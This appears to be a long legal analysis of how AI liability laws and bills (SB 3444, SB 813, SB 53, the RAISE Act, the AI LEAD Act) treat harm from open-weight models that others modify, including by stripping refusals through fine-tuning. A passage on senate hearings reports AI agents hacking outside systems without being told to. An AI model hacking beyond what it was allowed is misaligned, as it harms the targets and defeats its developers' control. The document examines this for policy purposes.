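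OpenAI told *Wired* that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", which overstates the bill's protection because it doesn't cover smaller harms or reckless conduct. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill's standard for developers was very low, because the law does not normally require victims of highly dangerous activities to prove a guilty state of mind. Her comparison assumes that courts would treat AI development as a highly dangerous activity, which Ramakrishnan doubts. But SB 3444 also requires less of developers than ordinary negligence law does, so her criticism holds even if he is right.

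The bill stalled, returning to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, after a series of deadline extensions (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July the governor instead signed a law that requires annual independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

### How SB 813 lost its shield

In March 2025, California Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of an unrelated bill, SB 813, with a plan for private organizations, designated by the attorney general, to certify AI models. His office presented this as a voluntary exchange in which developers that met the organizations' standards would gain legal protection.

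The March 26 text of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025) made certification "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries" a defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except a claim of intentional misconduct. The defense also covered parties other than developers. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover from either the company or the developer.

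The March text did not explain how this would work for modified models. It required each certifying organization to propose technical thresholds for deciding which updates needed renewed certification. If stripping a model's refusals fell below the threshold, the stripped copy might still have counted as certified. If it went above the threshold, the copy would have lost its certificate, but the original developer could have argued that the victim was really suing over the base model, which was still certified. Either way, the developer could have kept its immunity even though the dangerous copy was very different from the model the certifier had examined.

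After the committee's criticism, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A victim could rebut it by showing, for example, that the developer had never tested the effects of fine-tuning. The change greatly weakened the developer's protection, because victims already have to prove carelessness in a negligence case. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill in this form and records that the Judiciary Committee had approved it 10 to 0.

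The law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, dropped even the presumption. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides that an audit performed under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from the development, modification or use of AI. The law does not require anyone to have an audit, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability under it. The state has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for designating expert auditors.

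The final law is therefore not a safe harbor. In the stripped-safeguard case, the developer could show the jury an audit, but the victim could reply that the auditor had examined only the model with its refusals in place. In the added-capability case, an audit confirming that the filtering had worked and was hard to undo would be strong evidence of care. Modifiers could also use audits as evidence of care, which might encourage a university to have its diagnostic model checked.

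### A shield without conditions

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress stop states from penalizing developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Unlike the other proposals, it would not require the developer to publish or test anything. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the proposal to the statutory defenses that protect gun manufacturers. Proskauer, another law firm, says the proposal differs from section 230 because it concerns state penalties for unlawful conduct. Section 230 is the federal law that keeps online platforms from being treated as the publishers of their users' posts.

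The word "penalize" is ambiguous. It plainly covers fines, but perhaps not damages that a court awards to a victim. The White House also wants states to keep enforcing laws of general applicability against AI developers, and negligence law is such a law. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) describes the recommendation more broadly, as opposing developer liability for other people's unlawful use. On that reading, the developer in the stripped-safeguard case would be protected even if it had known exactly what the attacker could do with its model.

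Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, combined with a rule overriding state AI laws. They had published no text by mid-September. If the final bill overrode state negligence claims without giving victims a federal one, it would in effect be a safe harbor. A House Democrat has floated a draft that would make it easier for victims to sue, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

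### Exempting open releases

The European Union's exclusion for noncommercial open-source software and the exceptions that Wu and Atkinson propose are exemptions of this kind. The EU's exclusion removes only liability without fault, so claims based on carelessness are still possible.

An exemption like this suits a graduate student who publishes a small model, and it spares hobbyists legal fees. It suits a powerful model much less, because it depends on the license and the developer's motive, which don't affect what an attacker can do. The developers in the stripped-safeguard and added-capability cases would both be exempt if their releases qualified, even though only one of them took the danger seriously.

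A broad exemption would also give a company a reason to publish a model it would otherwise have kept closed. Suppose it expects $30 million in liability if it offers the model through its own service and none if it gives the weights away. It might then give the weights away, even though doing so would leave it unable to stop an attack. Limiting the exemption to noncommercial releases reduces this incentive, but only if courts treat giving a model away to sell something else as commercial.

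### The two cases under each design

The table assumes that the victim could otherwise prove a negligence claim.

| Rule | Stripped safeguard | Added capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at $10 million of fine-tuning | Developer remains answerable | Developer remains answerable, despite its filtering |
| Cutoff for any substantial change | Developer is protected if removing refusals counts as substantial | Developer is probably protected |
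| RISE Act | No protection | No protection |
| SB 3444 | Developer is protected only if the harm is large enough, the model acted without meaningful human intervention and the developer was not reckless | Developer is protected if the harm is large enough and it was not reckless |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Developer is protected if the model in question still counts as certified | The same |
| SB 813, as signed | No protection, but an audit is evidence | The same |
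| Noncommercial open-source exemption | Developer is protected from the kinds of liability it covers, if the release qualifies | The same |

None of these rules reliably holds the developer in the stripped-safeguard case responsible while protecting the developer that filtered its data. SB 3444 tends toward that result because it covers biological weapons more fully than hacking, but it would give the same protection to a developer that filtered no data.

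### Certainty for developers and losses for victims

The best argument for safe harbors is that negligence law does not specify in advance how much care a developer must take. Critics of SB 1047 made the same complaint. The RISE Act's findings state that unclear liability has slowed the use of AI in the professions, and SB 813's early findings claimed that less litigation risk would encourage investment. A group of academics and civil society experts told the Judiciary Committee that independent specialists could update standards faster than a government agency.

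Legal certainty matters especially to a developer that wants to publish its weights, because it can control its own testing but not what millions of strangers do with the model. A rule based only on its conduct before release would let it know its legal position. Insurers might benefit too, because they can check whether a developer holds a certificate far more easily than they can estimate what everyone who downloads a model will do.

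Immunity mostly transfers a risk to someone else rather than making it insurable. If the developer owes nothing, a power company, for example, has to insure itself against an attack carried out with a model it never chose to use. A legislature worried about unlimited damages could cap them and require developers to carry insurance up to the cap. Developers would then know the most they could lose, and victims would still receive some compensation.

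Immunity also weakens the incentive to take precautions. Suppose a $5 million precaution would cut the chance of a $2 billion catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, preventing $10 million of expected harm. A careful developer would pay for it, but a developer with complete immunity would save $5 million by skipping it, unless the conditions of its immunity required it. The Judiciary Committee feared that certification would encourage this kind of "check-the-box" approach.

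How well a safe harbor works depends heavily on who writes its conditions. Under SB 3444, the developer would largely write its own conditions, which Gabriel Weil called "a very weak requirement" in exchange for nearly total protection. Under the early version of SB 813, private certifiers would have written them, and the committee expected certifiers to lower their standards as they competed for customers. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself. But the technology industry also opposed the bill, and the trade group TechNet complained that companies would have too little influence over the standards.

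The signed version of SB 813 deals with some of these conflicts. A designated auditor may charge the company it examines a market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Working groups on the standards must include AI safety experts as well as engineers from competing companies. An auditor may still be lenient with a customer it hopes to keep, but a lenient audit does less damage when a jury is free to disbelieve it. Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good private standards, and the final law is close to that position.

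### Whether the danger was latent or added

The RISE Act, SB 813 and SB 3444 do not distinguish between a danger that was latent in the base model and one that a modifier added. Three of the proposals for dividing liability come closer to making this distinction, but each has a flaw. The Future of Life Institute's foreseeability test may deny protection to a developer that filtered its data, while Zhang's control test is too generous to a developer whose base model had a latent dangerous capability. Stripping a model's refusals clearly increases the risk, so Hacker and Holweg's risk test could shift responsibility to an attacker who only uncovered a danger already in the base model.

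A better safe harbor would depend on how hard it was to make the base model dangerous, not on how much a particular modifier spent. Before release, the developer would have a competent team try to give the model a dangerous ability, using the money, data and expertise that a plausible attacker might have. The developer would gain some protection if the team failed, but none if it succeeded with $2.50 of fine-tuning, even if someone later spent $30 million training the model to work in Finnish. Because the developer holds the records, it should have to prove that the test was sound.

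No test can settle the matter completely, because people may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release. Williams and colleagues also doubt that original developers can predict or mitigate the risks of every modification. The protection should therefore be a presumption of due care that a victim can rebut, and cover only the dangers the team tested for.

Such a presumption could also reduce a developer's financial incentive to remain ignorant. In the earlier example of a $50 million lawsuit, the developer expected to lose $5 million if it looked for danger and $2 million if it did not. If the presumption cut the chance of losing to 3 percent for a developer that looked and acted on what it found, its expected loss would fall to $1.5 million. Looking would then be the cheaper choice as long as it cost less than $500,000.

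## How laws and bills after SB 1047 treat modification by others

Since the veto of SB 1047, California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful AI models that contain much less about modified copies than SB 1047 did. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. The laws mainly require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Members of Congress have proposed going further by letting victims sue, but as of early October 2026 the newest of these proposals had only just been announced.

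The table covers the two state laws and the AI LEAD Act, a detailed federal bill. New York has two columns because the legislature replaced the text it first passed.

| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as the developer? | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties require revenue above $500 million | Anyone who has trained such a model and spent over $100 million on computation for models of this kind | Same as SB 53 | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system |
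| Does fine-tuning computation count toward the threshold? | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | There is no threshold |
| Can a modifier become a developer? | Probably only by using more than 10^26 operations itself | Only in rare cases | Same as SB 53 | Yes |
| Does the original developer owe anything for derivatives? | No specific duty, but it may have to report a catastrophe | It had to test for dangerous modification and withhold an unreasonably risky model | Same as SB 53 | It may owe damages if it was careless or the model was defective |
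| Can a victim sue under it? | No | No | No | Yes |

### California's SB 53

Under *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is someone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 used the same figure but also required the training to cost more than $100 million. SB 53 places further duties on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

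Fine-tuning counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the total as cumulative. The law is less clear about whose computation counts. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another company fine-tunes it with 2×10^25. The finished model has taken 1.1×10^26 operations, enough to make it a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to pass the threshold, and neither company has. Read this way, the law gives nobody any duties for the model.

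A court would probably count only the computation each company used itself, because the legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Counting the first company's computation toward the second company's total would close the gap, but it would also make anyone who spent $70 fine-tuning a frontier model a frontier developer, who would have to publish a report before sharing the result.

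A modifier would then need more than three times the computation SB 1047 required to become a developer. A company that spent $28 million fine-tuning one of the largest models would have had full safety duties under SB 1047 but has none under SB 53. The original developer also has no particular duty under SB 53 to prevent harm from that company's version.

SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment by the original developer. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it deploys a model. It must also publish a general framework describing how it assesses dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before deployment.

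SB 1047 would have required developers to explain in detail how their tests dealt with modification. SB 53 does not mention such tests. A developer could apparently comply with SB 53 by writing that it tests each model only as released and then following that plan, even if it knew that someone would strip the model's refusals within days. A developer that promised to fine-tune a dangerous copy before every open release but skipped this step could owe a penalty for breaking its own framework. SB 53 therefore gives developers some reason to promise less, although researchers would likely criticize a framework that ignored modification, as would a victim's lawyers after an accident.

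SB 53's reporting duty covers modified copies more broadly than SB 1047's did. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not limit this duty to derivatives under the developer's control. If someone used a modified open-weight model to kill 60 people with a biological weapon, the original developer would probably have to report what it learned. It would not have to warn other users or ask websites to remove the copy.

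The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what this developer might worry about. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If the attacker in the stripped-safeguard case directed the attack on the power company, it would fall outside this part of the definition, however much damage it did. SB 1047 would have covered an attack on critical infrastructure that was directed by a person and caused $500 million in damage.

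SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 about information that was already available elsewhere. Under SB 1047, a developer could have argued that the information its model gave was already available from a smaller model outside the bill. SB 53 excludes information available elsewhere only if the other source is not a general-purpose AI model, so a developer can point to a textbook but not to a competitor's chatbot.

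Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $100 million in revenue that published the weights of a frontier model would have to publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses and any restrictions, but the penalty section sets no fine for failing to do so. SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have exceeded $10 million and would have depended on the model's cost, not the company's revenue.

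### The RAISE Act before and after its amendment

In 2025, the New York State Legislature passed a bill much closer to SB 1047, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). It barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also had to adopt appropriate safeguards and describe tests of whether someone could modify the model, or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that increased that risk. Making a model "foreseeably available" to others for modification counted as deployment.

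Ordinary fine-tuning would not have made anyone a large developer under the bill. Someone who bought all the rights to a frontier model would have taken over the developer's duties. The bill also covered distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the computation cost more than $5 million. But a company that spent $6 million on distillation would have had no duties unless it had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. The distillation provision would therefore have mattered mostly for smaller models made by companies that were already covered.

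The passed text also contained a rule about harm by other people, which applied only if three conditions held:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
2. The other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
3. Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

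If any condition was not met, the harm did not count as resulting from the developer's activities. The rule would have mattered most for biological and other weapons, because the bill's other kind of critical harm required a model to act without meaningful human intervention. The bill's first version had allowed "limited" human intervention, which might have covered more attacks by people using models stripped of their safeguards.

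The word "probable" could have protected almost every developer. Someone will almost certainly remove a popular model's refusals, but the chance of a biological attack with the modified copy may be small. If "probable" meant more likely than not, a 5 percent chance of killing thousands of people would not have counted. A court might instead have asked whether such an attack was the kind of thing that made the release dangerous, which would have been closer to ordinary negligence law.

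The condition about prevention would have helped a developer that had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data and shown that the filtering was hard to undo. A developer that relied only on refusal training would have had more difficulty. It could have argued that no safeguard survives determined fine-tuning, but the victim's side could have answered that filtering would have made the attack harder. The bill required only that the developer could have mitigated the conduct, not stopped it. It left unclear whether keeping the weights private counted as a "security measure".

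New York later removed this rule through a chapter amendment, a follow-up law containing changes that the governor and legislators agreed on before the governor signed the original bill. The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole article containing the rule and replaced it with one that closely follows SB 53.

| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
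|---|---|---|
| Releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Testing for dangerous modification | Required | Not mentioned |
| Records of tests | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | No such requirement |
| Harm by an intervening person | Counts only if all three conditions hold | No special rule |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

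Removing the rule did not make developers responsible for more harm, because the rule had limited the harms they were supposed to prevent, and the same amendment removed the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Part of the idea remains, since a catastrophic risk must still be "foreseeable and material" and the developer's conduct must materially contribute to it. A large developer may also still argue that another person was responsible, but whether anyone could reasonably have prevented the harm is no longer a condition.

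New York's amended law is somewhat stricter than California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and must describe their practices "in detail". A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules requiring further reports. It could require developers to disclose whether they tested modified copies, which would fill one of the main gaps in the statute without a new law.

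IRMI, an insurance publisher, confirms that victims cannot sue under the act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would let victims sue under product liability law over AI systems of any size. A developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about its product. It could also be strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

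The bill would solve two problems that victims of modified models face under existing law. It covers any "sale or distribution", so a developer probably could not avoid liability by giving its weights away. Its definition of harm also includes emotional distress and damage to reputation, which would help the person in the image case.

A deployer (someone who uses or operates an AI system) is liable as a developer if it makes a "substantial modification", a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function or design that the original developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. The original developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by such a change, but can still be liable for carelessness.

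This exception would rarely protect the developer in the stripped-safeguard case, since anyone can anticipate that people will remove refusals. Even if a court called the removal a substantial modification, it was not the sole cause of the harm, because the latent hacking ability came from the base model. The developer in the added-capability case has a better argument about causation, but its decision to filter the training data may show that it anticipated the change.

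Because the bill treats predictable changes as insubstantial, someone who strips a model's refusals has not made a "substantial" change in the bill's sense, however drastic the change is. An attacker who intentionally misused the system would still be liable as a developer, but a person who published the stripped model and left the attack to someone else might not be. The victim could argue that this person is a developer under the bill's general definition, which includes anyone who "designs" a system, because the bill lists fine-tuning as part of design.

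In the hospital case, the developer authorized the university's fine-tuning, so the bill does not count it as a substantial modification. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the bill requires the court to dismiss a deployer that is not liable as a developer. The careless university could therefore be dismissed from the federal lawsuit, unless the court decided that fine-tuning had made it a designer. The patient could probably still sue the university for negligence under state law, since the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict.

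To win most claims about a defective design against the original developer, a victim would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This would be easier for a biological attack than for a cyberattack, because hacking is harder to filter out of training data. The bill counts the selection of training data as part of design, and a victim could cite *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that filtering works reasonably well for biology.

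The bill's warning provisions are weaker than the rule many states already apply to products. Under them, a victim must prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the product left its control. If the developer discovered six months later that medical fine-tuning made its model overconfident, these provisions would not require it to tell the university. The bill would let states keep stronger rules.

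The bill would also bar a developer from using a contract with a deployer, or its general terms, to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm. Such language would be unenforceable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary. But the bill does not expressly ban an indemnity from the modifier. SB 1047's rule against shifting liability was clearer on this point.

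The bill is least clear about how to divide the loss. If both the developer and the deployer contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". That wording combines two incompatible rules. If a jury assigned 30 percent of a $10 million loss to the original developer and the modifier had disappeared, the developer might owe only its $3 million portion, or the full $10 million under joint and several liability. Legislators should settle this before passing the bill, because many people who modify models dangerously will be unable to pay.

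Under one provision of the bill, a deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been if the developer is beyond the reach of American courts. An American company using a Chinese open-weight model might therefore be liable for harm caused by flaws that came with the base model. This protects victims and gives companies a reason to check the models they adopt, though small companies may be unable to. At the end of August 2026, PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation, still listed the bill as introduced.

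### A duty to users and a law against rogue agents

The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released as a discussion draft in March 2026, would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. That duty fits a teenager harmed by a chatbot better than the power company, which never used the model involved in the attack. The draft would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks, including much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would preserve generally applicable law, including the common law, so an ordinary negligence claim over a modified model should survive.

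Senators began to discuss criminal penalties after AI companies disclosed that their own models had hacked into outside systems. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, several senators from both parties argued that makers and users of advanced models should face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the other Republicans on the panel instead stressed competition with China.

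The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the existing law against hacking, fits these incidents badly. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, but nobody at the companies had told the models to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, replied that after several such incidents a company can no longer claim that it doesn't know what its models might do.

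Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill's standard for developers appears stricter than the liability for "reckless" design that Hawley had spoken of. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew or should have known that their agents could hack and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agents would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

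The knowledge condition would offer an open-weight developer little protection. Moonshot published its model's 81 percent score on a hacking test, so it could hardly deny knowing that the model could hack. A case would depend on whether safeguards that a modifier can cheaply remove are "reasonable", and on whether an agent that a stranger built from a copy without those safeguards is still the original developer's agent. Both questions are already hard in a claim for damages, and they are a poor basis for sending someone to prison unless Congress answers them clearly in the statute.

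The attacker in the stripped-safeguard case is much easier to prosecute, because someone who deliberately uses a model to break into a power company already violates existing law. The bill would matter mainly for the original developer and for a careless operator. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the hearing, saw a place for criminal law but thought the need to prove intent could limit it. He pointed to state tort law as a flexible alternative and urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

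A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' agents. Most victims of modified models are third parties, so the draft could be important for them. As with Hawley and Murphy's bill, much would depend on whose agent a modified copy is.

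### From preventing harm to disclosing risks

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have banned some releases as too dangerous. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not prohibit publishing an unreasonably dangerous model, provided that the developer reports its assessments honestly and follows its own framework.

Legislators had several reasons for the change. Newsom's veto message had called for rules based more firmly on evidence, and he commissioned experts to recommend some. Senator Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to reflect their report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. According to the law's findings, the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but their reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. It was also easier to require more of a practice that companies had accepted than to define an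 unreasonable release.

Disclosure requirements also address critics' complaint that nobody knew which tests would satisfy SB 1047, because a developer can easily tell whether it has published a report. Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis. Because New York adopted nearly the same text, companies could prepare similar documents for both states.

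The change leaves potential victims with less protection. A published report helps an attentive customer choose a safer model, but a power company does not choose which model an attacker downloads. Disclosure protects such victims only indirectly, by embarrassing careless developers, informing regulators and giving other companies time to defend themselves. Disclosure works poorly if the developer does not care about its reputation or leaves out of its report what modified copies can do.

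Neither legislature claimed that disclosure was enough. Both laws include a finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but neither makes due care a duty that the attorney general can enforce. California's law also acknowledges that smaller companies' models may become dangerous enough to need further legislation, a concern Newsom also raised in objecting to SB 1047.

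That duty therefore comes from ordinary tort law, which both statutes expressly preserve. Someone injured by a modified model can still sue for negligence, and the new documents may help. If a developer's report showed that its model could plan a cyberattack, the developer could not plausibly deny knowing this. If most large developers wrote that they fine-tuned dangerous copies of their models before open release, a jury might think that a competitor should have done so. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the published versions but must keep that information for five years, and a victim's lawyers could ask a court to order its disclosure.

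SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act give victims less help in proving negligence than a ban on dangerous releases would have. Courts often treat a violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury. Under the first version of the RAISE Act, a victim could have argued that a developer was negligent because it broke the law by releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. A missing transparency report would help a victim much less, because the attacker would probably have downloaded the model anyway. The AI LEAD Act would treat a system as defective if it violated an applicable product safety statute, but this would not help victims use SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, which regulate what developers publish and report, not how safe a model must be.

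US senators have discussed requiring developers to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, a duty that would resemble the core of SB 1047. They have also discussed letting the government block some releases (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). For modified models, the value of the duty would depend on whether "reasonable steps" meant that, before publishing a model's weights, developers had to test what other people could turn it into.

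## Whether this liability favors companies with closed models

A law that made original developers pay for harm done with modified copies would probably cost open-weight developers the most. Critics of SB 1047 feared that such a law would hand the market to a few large companies. Fei-Fei Li thought the bill "might protect the Big Tech," according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Mozilla warned that a few large companies already dominated AI and that the bill would further this trend, as MLex reported in *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). This entrenchment argument has four steps:

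1. The developer of a closed model can monitor modifiers and cut them off, while an open-weight developer cannot.
2. Equal liability for modified copies therefore costs the open-weight developer more.
3. So companies publish the weights of fewer models.
4. Customers then depend on a few companies with closed models, which face less competition.

### Which costs reflect real danger

The difference in risk described in the first step would exist even without liability, because only the developer of a closed model can stop someone it notices modifying the model.

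The second step mixes that difference with costs that liability itself creates. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and people do $4 million of harm a year with modified copies of the closed model and $40 million with modified copies of the open one. If each company pays for all the harm done with its model, the open-weight developer pays $36 million more, which is no more unfair than making a dangerous factory pay more than a safe one. But suppose the open-weight developer also spends $10 million a year defending itself against claims it eventually defeats, while the closed developer spends $2 million. The extra $8 million compensates no victims and is a cost of liability itself, which clearer legal standards could reduce.

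*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Stanford HAI, 2023) predicted that liability for downstream harm would probably hurt open developers disproportionately. The cost of liability could plausibly be disproportionate to a developer's income, since a free model earns little directly, but it may be proportionate to the harm. It may even be too low, because a victim who cannot tell which open-weight model an attacker used cannot sue its developer.

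The third step is similarly ambiguous. *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, suggested that Meta might have to keep its weights private to comply with SB 1047, and some of the bill's supporters accepted that outcome. They had a point about any model that could cause a catastrophe once someone had removed its safeguards. Liability does unnecessary damage when it leads a company to withhold a model that it could reasonably have published.

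The fourth step holds only if customers cannot find other open models. Open weights also do less for competition than their advocates sometimes suggest. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, denied that open weights were a panacea for democratizing AI. A company that downloads a free model still depends on somebody else to train the next one.

### Who pays for an exemption

The main reply to the entrenchment argument is that exempting open releases would subsidize them at the victims' expense. The table uses invented figures to show a company deciding how to release a new model.

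| | Closed service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Company's earnings before liability | $50 million | $55 million |
| Expected harm to victims | $4 million | $40 million |
| Company's earnings if it pays for all harm | $46 million | $15 million |
| Company's earnings if the law exempts only open releases | $46 million | $55 million |

With the exemption, the company publishes the weights and earns $9 million more than it would from a closed service, while expected harm rises by $36 million. The victims in effect subsidize the company by $40 million without their consent. The subsidy is also poorly targeted, because it grows with the danger of the model.

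English judges made a similar point in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), which Ramakrishnan quotes. They reasoned that if the profit from a dangerous machine will not pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without the machine. Choi's comparison of open-source immunity with the old immunity for charities supports the same reply.

Ramakrishnan answers with his general objection to strict liability, that it leaves out benefits the developer cannot charge for. An open-weight model may help safety researchers, protect the privacy of people who run it on their own computers, and reduce the power of the largest AI companies.

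In the example, publishing the model is better for society if other people gain over $31 million more from the open weights than from the closed service, after subtracting what they pay the company. Under full liability, the company would keep the model closed even if this extra gain were $300 million, while under the exemption it would publish the model even if the gain were only $1 million. A court applying negligence law can consider the size of the gain, though imperfectly, because the jury sees the injured person but not the thousands of people the model has helped.

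Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market or reduced their production. He cites a finding that vaccine research flourished after Congress shielded manufacturers from liability. But Congress also created a program to compensate people injured by vaccines, and regulators test vaccines before they go on sale. The example is therefore a good argument for a shield only when it is combined with compensation.

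Another answer is to keep strict liability and pay developers separately for the good they do. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, suggests grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decisions about particular abilities. Even a generously subsidized company would lose money each time its model wrote useful code that somebody then misused, so it would still train the model to refuse too often.

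That objection is strong for a model's individual answers but weaker for the choice between open and closed release, because publishing weights is a single, visible act that a government can pay for. In the example, a grant of slightly more than $31 million would persuade a fully liable company to publish. Officials would have to estimate the public benefit, as a court would under negligence law, but taxpayers would bear the cost instead of the people injured.

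American politicians are already considering support for open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote the adoption of American open models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended an American open-weight initiative. A government can support open models in these ways without taking away anyone's right to sue.

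### Large developers, small developers and their customers

Some open-source developers are large companies, though people who worry about entrenchment often speak as if all of them were small. Meta, for example, could hire as many lawyers as OpenAI or Google. One startup founder quoted by MLex thought that Meta might treat SB 1047's reporting duties as a routine business expense.

The bill largely spared small developers, because its duties began at $100 million spent on training or $10 million on fine-tuning. Mozilla argued that the fine-tuning threshold could still cover many small open-source developers, but few small developers spend that much fine-tuning one model. a16z claimed that even early-stage startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that several had raised more than that from investors, not that they had spent it on a single model. The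 firm also thought that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, although the bill left the duties for most modified copies with the original developer.

Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face raised a better objection, which Sharon Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. Public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train models, and the bill might have covered some of theirs. Such a group might have little money, but the bill valued computation at market prices, so training on a donated supercomputer would still have counted toward the threshold.

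Compliance costs can still favor large companies among the developers a law covers. a16z noted that even well-funded startups spend most of their money on computation, which leaves little for lawyers. If an audit and the related paperwork cost $3 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a company with $30 million in revenue, but only 0.03% for one with $10 billion. This cost comes from regulation rather than from paying victims, and it affects small closed developers as much as small open ones.

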